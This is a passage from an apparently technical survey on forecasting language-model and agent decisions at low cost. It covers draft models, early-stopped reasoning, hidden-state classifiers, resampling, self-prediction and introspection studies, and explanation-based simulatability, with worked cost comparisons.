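Predicting several actions in a row is harder than predicting one. In the same study, the share of chains predicted exactly fell from 20.9% for one step to 2.4% for three and 1.2% for five. If each step had an independent 20.9% chance of matching, three steps would match only 0.9% of the time and five almost never. The actual rates were higher, presumably because some stretches of work are routine. *LEAP* reports a similar pattern on OpenAGI, where the draft's first guess was right in 71% of rounds and, when it was, the next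 guess was right 81% of the time.

### When the better draft is the worse purchase

A more accurate draft takes longer to run. To work out when the extra accuracy is worthwhile, Xu and colleagues divide the work into rounds. In each round, the draft proposes up to k actions, the target works out its own action in each resulting situation at the same time, and the software keeps the proposals that match. When tools respond quickly, the speed-up over the agent working alone is approximately

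S = c / (β + D)

Here c is the average number of steps completed per round, β is the time spent waiting for the target, and D is the time spent drafting. Both times are in units of one ordinary target step. β is usually a little above 1 because a round has to wait for the slowest answer it needs. With three proposals per round on OpenAGI, the measurements were:

| Draft | Agreement rate | c | β | D | Formula | Measured speed-up |
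|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, untrained | 12.8% | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 0.6B, trained | 75.0% | 2.05 | 1.19 | 0.18 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 32B target without reasoning | 76.6% | 2.19 | 1.27 | 0.61 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

The 32B model agreed slightly more often and completed more steps per round, but drafting took over three times as long, which eliminated most of the speed-up.

The same calculation applies to the size of a trained draft. On OpenAGI, where a target step took about a second, the 4B draft agreed with the target more often than the 0.6B one but gave a slightly smaller speed-up, 1.46 compared with 1.50. The uncertainty ranges overlap, although a repeat run ranked the two drafts the same way. On BFCL, a target step took about 11 seconds, so the larger draft's extra time hardly mattered, and its higher agreement raised the speed-up from 1.18 to 1.34.

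Someone who only wants a forecast faces a different calculation, because they don't have to run the target afterwards to check it. On OpenAGI, one guess from the trained 0.6B draft took about 0.07 of a target step. The 32B model without reasoning would take roughly 0.25, and a full rerun takes 1. Suppose these times stand for prices, and a correct forecast is worth V target steps to the predictor. The expected profits are then:

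| Method | Expected profit per forecast |
|---|---|
| Trained 0.6B draft | 0.750V − 0.07 |
| 32B target without reasoning | 0.766V − 0.25 |
| 32B target rerun with reasoning | 0.973V − 1 |

The draft is the best choice when V is below about 4.2, and the full rerun is best above that. The 32B model without reasoning is never the best choice, because anyone who values accuracy enough to choose it over the draft would do better with the full rerun.

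On τ²-bench, a draft's guess took 0.014 as much compute as a target step. If the target samples at temperature 0.6, a rerun at temperature zero is barely more accurate than the draft and takes about 70 times as much compute. If the target runs at temperature zero on a server whose conditions the predictor can reproduce, the rerun is right every time and is worth running once V exceeds about 2.7. The target's self-consistency therefore matters as much as the draft's quality.

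These calculations leave out the time needed to collect the training examples. The 932 examples for τ²-bench represent about three hours of running the target model, at 12 seconds a step. An operator who already keeps logs gets them free, but an outsider would have to pay for them or find another source.

The value of a correct forecast can also vary a great deal within a single task. Chen and colleagues found that 17% of tool calls took at least a second, and that these accounted for 97% of the time spent on tools. A predictor that missed all of these slow calls and got the rest right would have a hit rate of 83% but could hide only 3% of the waiting.

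A system can also skip guesses that are likely to be wrong. In their chess tests, Ye and colleagues pursued only the guesses that a separate predictor rated as more than 50% likely to be right. This cost less than always pursuing one guess and saved more time than always pursuing two.

Liu, Kundu and Beerel (2026), in *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents*, use a small model's past accuracy to decide when to rely on its draft of the agent's actions. They find action sequences that recur in past tasks and measure how often an untrained 4B model reproduces each one. If the model was right k times out of n, they estimate its reliability cautiously, using the low end of a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution. At the 5th percentile, for example, 9 successes out of 10 count as about 64%, while 18 out of 20 count as about 73%. The software relies on the draft only for sequences whose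 estimated reliability is above a chosen threshold.

Once the target, a 27B model, has confirmed the first action of such a sequence, the software can carry out the rest without running it. On the telecom tasks from τ²-bench, this skipped 7,154 of the target's decisions, and the agent still completed 2,274 of 2,285 tasks, as many as when the target made every decision. On AppWorld, a harder set of tasks involving everyday apps, the number completed fell from 70 to 68 out of 168. Nobody knows how many of the skipped decisions the target would have made differently.

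## Stopping the model before it finishes reasoning

Running the target without reasoning takes little compute, but it often changes the decision, as Xu and colleagues found with their 32B model on customer-support tasks. A predictor can also let the target start reasoning and stop it partway. The choice of which tool to use is usually settled before the reasoning begins, but the answer to a mathematics problem often changes until late in the run.

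### Forcing an answer early

To force an answer, the predictor cuts the reasoning off, inserts the marker that normally ends it, and adds the opening words of an answer. The model then completes the answer from the reasoning it has written so far. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this after every sentence to test whether the rest of the reasoning affected the answer.

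*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to 500 to 1,000 examples of each of four tasks. The table shows how often the forced answer was the same at every point, from before the first sentence of reasoning to after the last.

| Task | Decision | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool selection | One tool from a list, without arguments | 97.7% | 87.3% |
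| Exam questions | One of four options | 58.6% | 56.1% |
| Web search | A query with nearly the same meaning | 53.5% | 74.7% |
| Mathematics | A short number | 19.4% | 9.9% |

When a model is forced to answer before any reasoning, its answer matches the final one at least this often, because some runs change their answer and later change it back. The tool-selection result is much higher than the 42.5% that Xu and colleagues measured on τ²-bench without reasoning, but their agent also had to supply the right arguments and could choose to stop.

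An answer forced at a single point in the reasoning can be misleading. On exam questions, Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed 3.6 times per run on average, but only 0.6 times after Datta and colleagues filtered out brief changes. A predictor can reduce this problem by forcing an answer after each of several consecutive sentences and waiting until the answer stays the same.

The team also trained a classifier to decide when to stop Qwen3-4B. Stricter or looser settings gave these losses in accuracy:

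| Reasoning saved | Exam questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| About a quarter | 0.6 points | 1.3 points |
| About half | 2.9 points | 19.2 points |
| About three-quarters | 9.0 points | 42.3 points |
| Nearly all | 14.5 points | 56.4 points |

These are losses in accuracy, so the share of decisions that changed may be larger.

Forced answers do worst on problems the model has to solve step by step. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports tests of small Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The models gave the correct answer 2% of the time when stopped after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% after the full reasoning.

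The best stopping point also depends on the model. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) looked for the sentence that most raised a model's confidence in its answer. Across four sets of mathematics, logic and science problems, Google's Gemma 4 26B typically reached that sentence after 13–23% of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43–68%. The researchers excluded problems that the models could solve without reasoning, so these figures leave out many of the easiest decisions to predict.

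Confidence usually changed abruptly. In GPT-OSS-20B's mathematics runs, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Stopping one sentence too early can therefore lose most of the information. The study didn't cover agents that use tools over many steps, whose outcomes may not become fixed at any single point.

To force an early answer, the predictor must be able to give the model a partly written chain of reasoning and make it answer from there. This doesn't require access to the weights, but it can't be done through a hosted service that hides the reasoning or rejects such input.

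### Reading the choice from hidden states

Someone with the target's weights can train a classifier to predict the target's decision from its hidden states. They run the target on many examples, record its hidden states and final choices, and fit the classifier to them. If the classifier can predict the decision from the hidden state just before reasoning begins, the target only has to read the prompt for each new forecast.

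Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested this by predicting whether a model would call a tool or reply without one. They used Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, another small open-weight model, on two benchmarks. Their classifier was a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability.

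| Point in the run | How well the classifier ranked tool calls above other replies |
|---|---|
| Before any reasoning | AUC above 0.95 in three of the four tests and above 0.90 in the other |
| After 5–10% of the reasoning | Clearly lower |
| End of the reasoning | AUC close to 1 |

The forecasts made before reasoning agreed with those made at the end more than 80% of the time, and the forecasts made at the end almost always matched what the model did. Because of the dip at 5–10%, a forecast made after a little reasoning can use more compute and be less accurate than one made before reasoning starts.

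The researchers also shifted the hidden states along the direction that separated tool calls from other replies. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. Shifts of similar size in an unrelated direction reversed none. The information the classifier uses therefore seems to affect the decision.

Exam answers are harder to read this way. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Simple classifiers that used the hidden state at a single token did little better than chance. A classifier that combined the hidden states of multiple tokens, and learned how much weight to give each, did much better.

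On MMLU questions, that classifier predicted the model's final choice well from the start. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 runs, its confidence in one option stayed at or above 90% throughout. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its accuracy started near chance and improved gradually. Forced answers followed the same pattern.

The classifier's confidence can also determine when to stop. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU questions once the classifier was 95% confident, which saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the model's accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. Smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 settled on their MMLU answers later, so early forecasts may work better when the questions are easy for the model.

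### What the classifier is really reading

A classifier trained on hidden states can score well without detecting the choice the target model is about to make. It may have learned, for example, that most models call a weather tool when asked about the weather, which a predictor could learn from the question alone. A high AUC doesn't rule this out, because knowing what models usually do on each question also improves the ranking.

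The control is to test the classifier on questions where the target model's answer differs from the expected one. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) did this with Qwen3-8B on MMLU. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, the classifier predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time, so it wasn't just detecting the correct answer. But other models may make the same mistakes, so a stricter test would use questions where the target's answer differs from that of most other models, and compare the classifier with one trained only on the text.

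The stopping classifier that Datta and colleagues trained estimates whether the current answer will last, but doesn't identify the answer. It could do fairly well by recognizing easy questions, whose answers rarely change. A researcher can test for this by comparing different moments within the same run, where the question's difficulty is constant. Scalena and colleagues checked where in each run a similar classifier first signalled a settled answer. On the mathematics problems, it did so at the right sentence or within the next two in 92% of GPT-OSS-20B's runs, which difficulty alone couldn't explain.

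During reasoning, a classifier may also detect the next word instead of the decision. Models often name several options before choosing one, and the hidden state just before a name has to contain information about that name. Han and colleagues therefore trained two classifiers on the same hidden states, one to predict the next option the model would mention and one to predict its final answer.

On artificial logic puzzles, just before Qwen3.5-4B first mentioned a wrong option, the first classifier was right 97% of the time and the second was right 22% of the time, about 3 points above chance. The final answer became readable only just before the model wrote it, with accuracy rising from 18% sixteen tokens before the answer to 86% one token before.

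On MMLU the result was reversed. The classifier for Qwen3-8B's final answer beat always guessing the most common letter by 63 points, and the classifier for the next option beat it by 23. Even before the model had mentioned any option, the final-answer classifier was 40 points ahead. The two tests used different models, tasks and classifiers, so the cause of the reversal is unclear.

The order of the options can create another false signal. In yes-or-no tests, *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) avoids this by randomly assigning "yes" and "no" to the letters A and B, so a classifier can't succeed by learning a preference for one letter.

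### Resampling from the middle

Resampling estimates what the model would choose if it continued reasoning, whereas a forced answer shows what it would choose if it had to stop now. The predictor has the model complete a partly finished run many times with random sampling, then counts the final decisions.

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) introduced a version that does this at each token. It samples completions after each likely next token and weights the results by that token's probability. Suppose the next word is "so" with probability 0.6 or "but" with probability 0.4. If 90% of completions after "so" choose A, compared with 20% after "but", the chance of A before either word appears is

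0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

After the word appears, the chance jumps to 90% or falls to 20%. Researchers call such a place a forking point.

*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to two models with 8 billion parameters on 100 MMLU questions. With hundreds of completions per point, the chance of each answer stayed nearly constant or drifted slowly through most of a run, but changed sharply at a few forking points. Sampling noise can look like a fork when there are few completions per point.

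The full dataset took 1.77 billion tokens, or almost 9 million for each question and model. To use fewer tokens, Bigelow and colleagues looked for sudden changes and pooled results from neighbouring points between those changes. With five completions at every fourth token, this was as accurate as using about five times as many completions without pooling. But pooling gave no advantage at the largest forks, and checking only every 16 tokens missed much of the change around a fork.

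Resampling whole sentences needs fewer starting points, but the model may write the same thing again. *Thought Anchors* (2025) therefore proposes a measure that counts only replacement sentences with a different meaning. Without this filter, a sentence that the model nearly always repeats can seem more important than it is.

Resampling, like forcing an answer, requires a model that can continue from partial reasoning. It is a poor way to forecast a single decision with little compute, but it can show where decisions of a certain kind usually become fixed, and so where to stop later runs. The evidence comes from short multiple-choice runs, so it may not apply to long tasks or open-ended decisions.

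### What a stopped run costs

Consider a run with 500 prompt tokens and 5,000 reasoning tokens, stopped after 10% of the reasoning. The predictor pays for 1,000 tokens instead of 5,500, or 18%. Generated tokens usually cost more than prompt tokens. If they cost five times as much, and the few tokens in the answer are ignored, the costs in units of one prompt token are:

| Method | Cost | Share of a full run |
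|---|---|---|
| Full run | 500 + 5 × 5,000 = 25,500 | 100% |
| Classifier or forced answer before reasoning | 500 | 2% |
| Forced answer after 500 reasoning tokens | 500 + 5 × 500 = 3,000 | 12% |
| The same, sending all the text again as a new request | 3,000 + 1,000 = 4,000 | 16% |
| Twenty completions from that point | 3,000 + 20 × 5 × 4,500 = 453,000 | About 18 full runs |

The classifier also needs training data. If collecting that data takes 1,000 full runs, and each forecast uses 2% of the compute of a full run, the classifier starts to save compute overall after about 1,020 forecasts.

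Stopping after 10% of the reasoning would be a poor choice in many of the cases above. It is too early for the typical Gemma or GPT-OSS run that Scalena and colleagues measured, and later than necessary for most tool choices, which rarely need any reasoning. Whoever is making the prediction also doesn't know in advance how long a run will be, so in practice they have to set a limit in tokens or use a signal such as the classifier's confidence.

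Most published scores compare the answer from a stopped run with the final answer of the same run. If the predictor starts a separate run, even an early answer that always matches that run's final answer is only as accurate as a full rerun. For a target that picks one option 70% of the time and the other 30%, a full rerun is right 58% of the time. But five runs stopped at 10% use 59% as much compute as one full run, and their majority answer would be right 63.5% of the time if each early answer matched its own run's final answer.

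Adding more runs that are stopped early doesn't help if the early answers are biased. If the target model usually favors B at first and switches to A after more reasoning, the majority of early answers will predict B, and adding runs will only make that wrong forecast more certain.

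## Models asked to predict themselves

One way to predict a model's decision is to ask the model what it would do. Without special training, models are poor at this, as Blandfort and Pawar found when models predicted how often they would behave in a given way. A model trained on its own past answers can predict simple features of a short answer better than a different model trained on the same answers. But it is still wrong about half the time, and running it on the question would cost less than asking for the prediction. Self-prediction can save money when the model reasons at length before deciding, but there is much less evidence about how well models predict such decisions.

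### Thirty thousand questions about the next answer

The usual test of self-prediction comes from *Looking Inward* by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024). They asked a model a question, such as which country comes next in the list "France, Japan, Portugal", and recorded its answer at temperature zero. In a separate conversation, they described the same question and asked the model to predict the second character of its answer. If the model had answered "Somalia", the correct prediction was "o".

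The questions were about a property of the answer, because a model could reproduce the whole answer by ignoring the words "suppose you were asked" and answering the question. Other properties were whether a number would be even or odd, whether an exam answer would be one of two given letters, and whether the model would choose the more profitable of two options. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning first.

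The researchers fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 such questions from six datasets, using the model's own behaviour as the correct answers, and tested it on other datasets. A model trained on the second character of country names, for example, had to predict the second character of animal names. GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

Before training, the models did about as well as a base-rate guess for each type of question. After training, GPT-4o beat that guess on some properties but not on others, such as the third word of its answer. The 49.4% averages very different targets. Being right half the time is no better than chance when predicting whether a number is odd or even, but quite good when predicting a letter of the alphabet. Some of the improvement may also come from the models refusing less often, because before training they refused about half of the hypothetical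 questions, and the researchers counted refusals as wrong.

### An outsider trained on the same answers

Binder and colleagues tested for privileged access by training a second model on the same examples of the target's behaviour and comparing its predictions with the target's predictions about itself.

| Target | Accuracy of the target's own forecasts | Accuracy of an outside model |
|---|---|---|
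| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| GPT-4 | 49.6% | 36.2% (GPT-4o) |

Llama and GPT-4o each predicted themselves better than the other could, so a difference in general ability doesn't explain the result. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, had an advantage of only 0.8 points in predicting itself. More data did little to help models predict each other. In a separate test, which also produced the 36.2% in the table, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. Using 35.2% reduces Llama's advantage from 17 points to 13.

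The team then changed a model's behaviour to see whether its forecasts would change too. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to forecast itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about forecasts. On prompts where GPT-4o's answers had changed, its forecasts matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7% of the time. Forecasts that change with the model could be useful to a predictor, since a record of old answers goes out of date when a developer updates the model. But the forecasts only partly followed the change, and fine-tuning on more of Claude's answers made models lose the ability to forecast themselves.

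Training also made the forecast probabilities more accurate. If a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should forecast "a" as the second character 70% of the time. The researchers sampled each prompt 20 times at temperature 1 and compared the forecast probabilities with the actual ones. For the second character of animal names, Llama's average error fell from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while an outside model trained on Llama's answers had an error of 21.3. The training examples contained only answers at temperature zero, not these probabilities. Llama's advantage over the outside model was clear for characters and first words, but not for questions about which option it would choose.

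The outsider also did as well as the target at predicting a decision that matters more in practice, which was whether a reply of "Are you sure?" would make Llama change its answer. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, and a GPT-4o trained on Llama's behaviour did so 76.5% of the time. A base-rate guess would have scored 50%.

Models mostly failed to predict features of longer responses. They did no better than the base-rate guess at predicting the name of a story's main character, whether a film review would be favourable, or how long a response would be.

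### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its own behavior by simulating it. In a single pass through the network, the model would first compute its answer and then the property of that answer it was asked to predict. For example, if a model is asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", its middle layers might compute "Fuji" and its later layers "u".

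This would explain why forecasts about long responses fail. Writing a film review takes hundreds of passes through the model, and a single pass has too few layers to do that much computation. It would also explain why GPT-3.5 did badly, since weaker models are worse at combining two steps without writing anything down. The models' good probability estimates are also consistent with this, because the simulated answer could be a set of likely words rather than one word.

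Self-simulation is still a hypothesis, because the researchers measured the models' outputs, not their internal activity. Someone with Llama's weights could test it by checking whether "Fuji" appears in the middle layers before the model outputs "u".

If the hypothesis is right, a self-forecast can draw only on what the model would have said immediately. That is enough to predict a one-word answer, but for a decision that follows thousands of tokens of reasoning, the forecast would just be the answer the model gives with no reasoning. A predictor can get that answer directly by forcing the model to answer early.

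### When the outsider is nearly the same model

Llama's lead over GPT-4o doesn't show that Llama has privileged access, because the two models differ in many ways. Each may predict the next animal in a list partly from which animals its own training makes likely. Llama's predictions would then match Llama's behavior better than GPT-4o's would, but they might match a second Llama trained from a different random initialization almost as well.

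Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this idea with 21 open-weight models. The models had 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, and some were copies that differed only in their random starting weights. None had any training in self-prediction. The researchers measured each model's preference between two similar sentences, one grammatical and one not, in two ways:

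- **Directly:** which sentence the model gives a higher probability, and by how much.
- **By asking:** how strongly the model favours one sentence when a prompt asks which is better English.

They then correlated each model's stated preferences with every model's direct preferences, including its own. The correlations were low, never above 0.25. A model's statements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of close relatives, and the correlation with unrelated models was about 0.03 lower. After the researchers controlled for how similar two models' probabilities were, a model's match with itself was slightly worse than expected. An experiment on predicting the next word gave the same pattern, even with nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where the models had no correct answer to agree on.

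These results make it plausible that similarity explains part of the 17-point lead, but they don't settle the question. The task concerned small differences in probability rather than decisions, and the models had no practice at predicting themselves. As *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) points out, the conclusion also rests on not finding an effect. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger or closed models might show one.

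In *Looking Inward*, the behaviour-change test comes closest to comparing near-copies, because the two versions of GPT-4o shared almost all their training. The newer version's forecasts matched its own behaviour better than they matched the older version's. But a model is always more similar to itself than to another version, so the similarity argument can also explain this result. A better test would train a near-copy of Llama on Llama's answers and compare its forecasts with Llama's own.

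The dispute matters most when the predictor can't query the target model. If near-copies predict each other well, someone trying to predict a customized agent could instead query the public model it was built from. Someone who can query the target gains little from a near-copy of the same size, because the copy takes as much compute to run.

### A test that counts the cost

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose that a model introspects only if its self-report is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They compare what weaker definitions count as introspection to a person who wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone else used on them while they slept, and correctly reports a fever. Anyone else could have made the same report by reading the thermometer.

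Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan had a model write a sentence and then judge whether its temperature setting was high or low. Song, Lederman and colleagues repeated this experiment with four GPT and Gemini models and varied the request. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a request for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. They were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from the same prompt and sentence, and did no better than chance at either.

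Temperature isn't a decision, but the condition on compute is closely relevant to predicting decisions, because a predictor needs to know which method gives the best forecast for a given amount of compute. The possible methods include asking the target itself and using small models trained on its record. Without a limit on compute, an outsider could always match a self-report by running the target in full. If compute were ignored altogether, a self-report could look impressive merely because it was compared with a poor outside method.

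By this standard, the self-forecasts in *Looking Inward* do badly. A third party could ask Llama for the next animal and read the second character of its answer. This takes a shorter prompt than asking for a forecast, and at temperature zero it is right nearly every time, compared with 48.5% for the self-forecasts averaged over all properties. Song and colleagues still cite the experiment as evidence that fine-tuned models have privileged access. That makes sense if the third party may use only other models, but someone with paid access to the target model has no reason to accept that restriction.

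Their definition is based on computation rather than money, so running a method on inefficient hardware doesn't count against it. Someone making predictions should count money instead, because a small model on their own machine may be much cheaper than its computation suggests if the target's provider charges a high price per token.

### What the input already reveals

A self-report can also look like evidence of privileged access when the input contains the answer. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined two other kinds of experiment that earlier researchers had taken as evidence of introspection. In the first kind, researchers calculate labels from a model's hidden states, show the model some labelled examples, and ask it to label new ones. Success seems to require access to those hidden states.

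In one such experiment, the prompt contradicted a known fact, for instance by stating that the capital of France is Rome. The labels had three categories, based on how strongly the hidden states favoured the true answer. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the same labels but gave it only the vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before the network had processed them.

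| Model that the labels came from | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of the classifier with two names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 46% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48% | 57% |

The classifier had no access to the false statement or the later hidden states. The researchers suggest that simple facts, such as how common a name is, might explain its success. In another experiment, they created labels unrelated to the text's meaning, and the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

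The second kind of experiment alters the model's activations directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added patterns representing a concept to the activations of Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Singh and colleagues tried a version of this on open-weight models and added cases where only the prompt drew attention to a concept, for example by telling the model it was obsessed with that concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these cases as injections too, and couldn't tell the two apart even when offered a separate answer for each. They may have been detecting that something was unusual rather than that someone had altered their activations.

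Singh and colleagues did not rerun the self-prediction experiment in *Looking Inward*. They accept that its result fits self-simulation, which would count as privileged access. They argue that introspection in the strong sense also requires the model to represent facts about its own internal states, not just use those states to produce an answer. A predictor can ignore this requirement, because a forecast is equally useful whether it comes from self-monitoring or from simulation. The control with the two names is more relevant. Before asking the model for a self-forecast, a predictor should check whether a classifier that needs little compute does just as well from the same input.

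### Forecasting a conclusion before the reasoning

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tests self-prediction without any fine-tuning, using a set of 796 items called Introspect-Bench. In one task, a model predicts a particular word of its answer to a writing request. In another, it predicts how it will judge an ethical dilemma after reasoning. In the third, it tries to work out which prompt produced a text, and in the fourth, it writes clues from which another copy of the same model can guess a secret word.

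On the word task, accuracy ranged from 38.2% for Hermes 4 405B to 60.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. Across the tasks, models generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021). This is weaker evidence than the cross-prediction results, because the outside models hadn't trained on the target's answers and the comparison didn't control for similarity. The word task also asks for the word itself, so when that is the first word, a model can succeed by starting its answer. Binder and colleagues avoided this shortcut by asking about properties of the answer.

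The same problem affects a training experiment in the study. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with arbitrary words. The model could then say what its first or second word would be, though it hadn't been trained to answer questions about this. It may have learned about itself, or it may just have learned to produce certain words after certain questions.

The dilemma task is closer to what a predictor needs. Each dilemma offers two actions, and the researchers kept 196 dilemmas on which three other models disagreed. They asked the target for three things:

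- **Its reasoned view.** The target reasoned step by step and stated a probability for each action. The researchers averaged the results of ten runs.
- **Its immediate view.** The target stated the probabilities without reasoning.
- **Its forecast.** The target stated, without reasoning, what probabilities it would give after reasoning.

They then measured how far the immediate view and the forecast were from the reasoned view, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

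KL(p‖q) = Σ p(i) · log( p(i)/q(i) )

Here p(i) is the reasoned probability of action i, and q(i) is the probability in the reply under test. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. In OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the forecast was on average much closer to the reasoned view than the immediate view was. Naphade and colleagues conclude that before models reason, they have access to their long-term behaviour.

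Matching a model's probabilities more closely may not improve the forecast of its choice. Suppose that, after reasoning, the target model assigns 70% to action A and 30% to action B.

| Reply without reasoning | Divergence from 70/30 | Favoured action |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate view of 90/10 | 0.154 | A |
| Forecast of 75/25 | 0.006 | A |
| 50/50 for every dilemma | 0.082 | Neither |

The forecast is far closer than the immediate view, but both favour A, so the forecast doesn't help a predictor who only wants to know which action the target will favour. Even answering 50/50 to every dilemma scores better than the immediate view, because the measure penalizes overconfidence heavily. GPT-5.2's forecasts could therefore have scored well just by being less confident. The measurements also use probabilities that the model wrote down, which may differ from how often it would choose each action.

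Self-simulation alone wouldn't produce this result, because a simulated immediate answer should match the immediate view. GPT-5.2 might instead have learned how reasoning usually changes an answer, for example by making it less extreme. Another model could have learned this too, but the comparison between models did not include GPT-5.2, so it can't show whether another model would have predicted GPT-5.2's reasoned views equally well.

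The study offers another explanation, based on Qwen3-32B. Asking this model for a forecast spread its attention more widely over the text in one late layer. When the researchers copied that attention pattern into the run that asked for an immediate view, it accounted for about 24% of the difference between the two answers. They suggest that the model considers the dilemma more broadly when asked for a forecast. If so, asking for a forecast may improve the immediate answer without the model knowing what its reasoning will conclude. A predictor could still use the forecast wording, since it adds almost no computation.

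### When asking is cheaper than running

A self-forecast needs a pass through the same large model as the decision itself, so any saving must come from the tokens the model doesn't have to generate. Take the earlier example of a 500-token prompt and 5,000 reasoning tokens, and add 50 tokens to ask for the forecast. If generated tokens again cost five times as much as prompt tokens, the costs in units of one prompt token are:

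| What the target normally does | Full run | Forced answer before reasoning | Self-forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers immediately | 500 | 500 | 550 |
| Reasons for 5,000 tokens, then answers | 25,500 | 500 | 550 |

For immediate answers, a self-forecast takes 10% more compute than the answer, and Binder and colleagues acknowledge that one could simply run the model. For answers that follow long reasoning, a self-forecast takes about 2% of the compute of a full run, but so does a forced answer. The self-forecast is then worth using only if it predicts the final decision better than the forced answer does. The dilemma test is one of the few that compare the two.

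Unlike a forced answer, a self-forecast needs only an ordinary prompt, so the predictor can get one even from a service that rejects partly written reasoning. But the predictor has to be able to switch reasoning off. Otherwise the model may work through the whole decision before giving its forecast, which would save no computation.

Training adds a large initial cost. Collecting 30,000 examples from a target that reasons for 5,000 tokens would take 30,000 full runs, so the forecasts would save money only after about 30,700 uses, even before counting the cost of fine-tuning. Whoever makes the forecasts would also need permission to fine-tune the model and have to check that the fine-tuned copy still behaves like the target.

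## Predictions from a model's explanations

A predictor may try to forecast the target's decision from one the target made in a slightly different case and the reasons it gave. These stated reasons made predictors 4 to 11 percentage points more accurate on yes-or-no judgements about short, structured cases, but didn't help them predict odd behaviour in ordinary conversations.

### One altered record

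Counterfactual simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's decisions on altered versions of an input. Researchers use it to evaluate explanations, because a good explanation should make those predictions more accurate.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses short medical records among other cases. In one record, a man in his forties has chest pain unlike angina and a flat ST segment on his heart trace, which can be a sign of poor blood flow. His blood pressure, blood sugar and cholesterol are normal. Suppose the target decides that he has heart disease and gives the flat segment as its main reason. The predictor should then forecast that the decision will change if the segment is made normal, but stay the same if only the cholesterol is changed. A vague reason, such as "several risk factors", wouldn't help with either forecast.

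To score an explanation, the researchers have a predictor forecast the target's decision on the altered record twice, with and without the explanation. Both times, the predictor sees the original record and the target's decision on it. They then run the target on the altered record and calculate the normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

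The NSG is the share of the possible improvement in prediction accuracy that the explanation achieves. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the explanation has added 10 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the NSG is 33%. A negative NSG means the explanation made predictions worse.

### The gain on structured cases

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on seven datasets. Six were tables of people's details, with questions such as whether a patient has diabetes, whether an employee will leave or whether someone earns over $50,000. The altered case was another record from the same table that differed in at most two fields. The seventh dataset consisted of dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of cases. Five models made the forecasts, and four of them were also among the targets. These are some of the results, averaged over the predictors:

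| Target model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Explanations helped for all 18 targets. The smallest models gave the least useful ones, but above a modest size, larger models weren't clearly better.

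Randomness in the targets explains only part of the remaining error. Mayne and colleagues ran two of the targets repeatedly to estimate the highest NSG that any predictor could reach. Their figures imply a maximum accuracy of about 94% for Qwen3-32B and 97% for Gemma 3 27B, while the predictors with explanations reached 81% for both.

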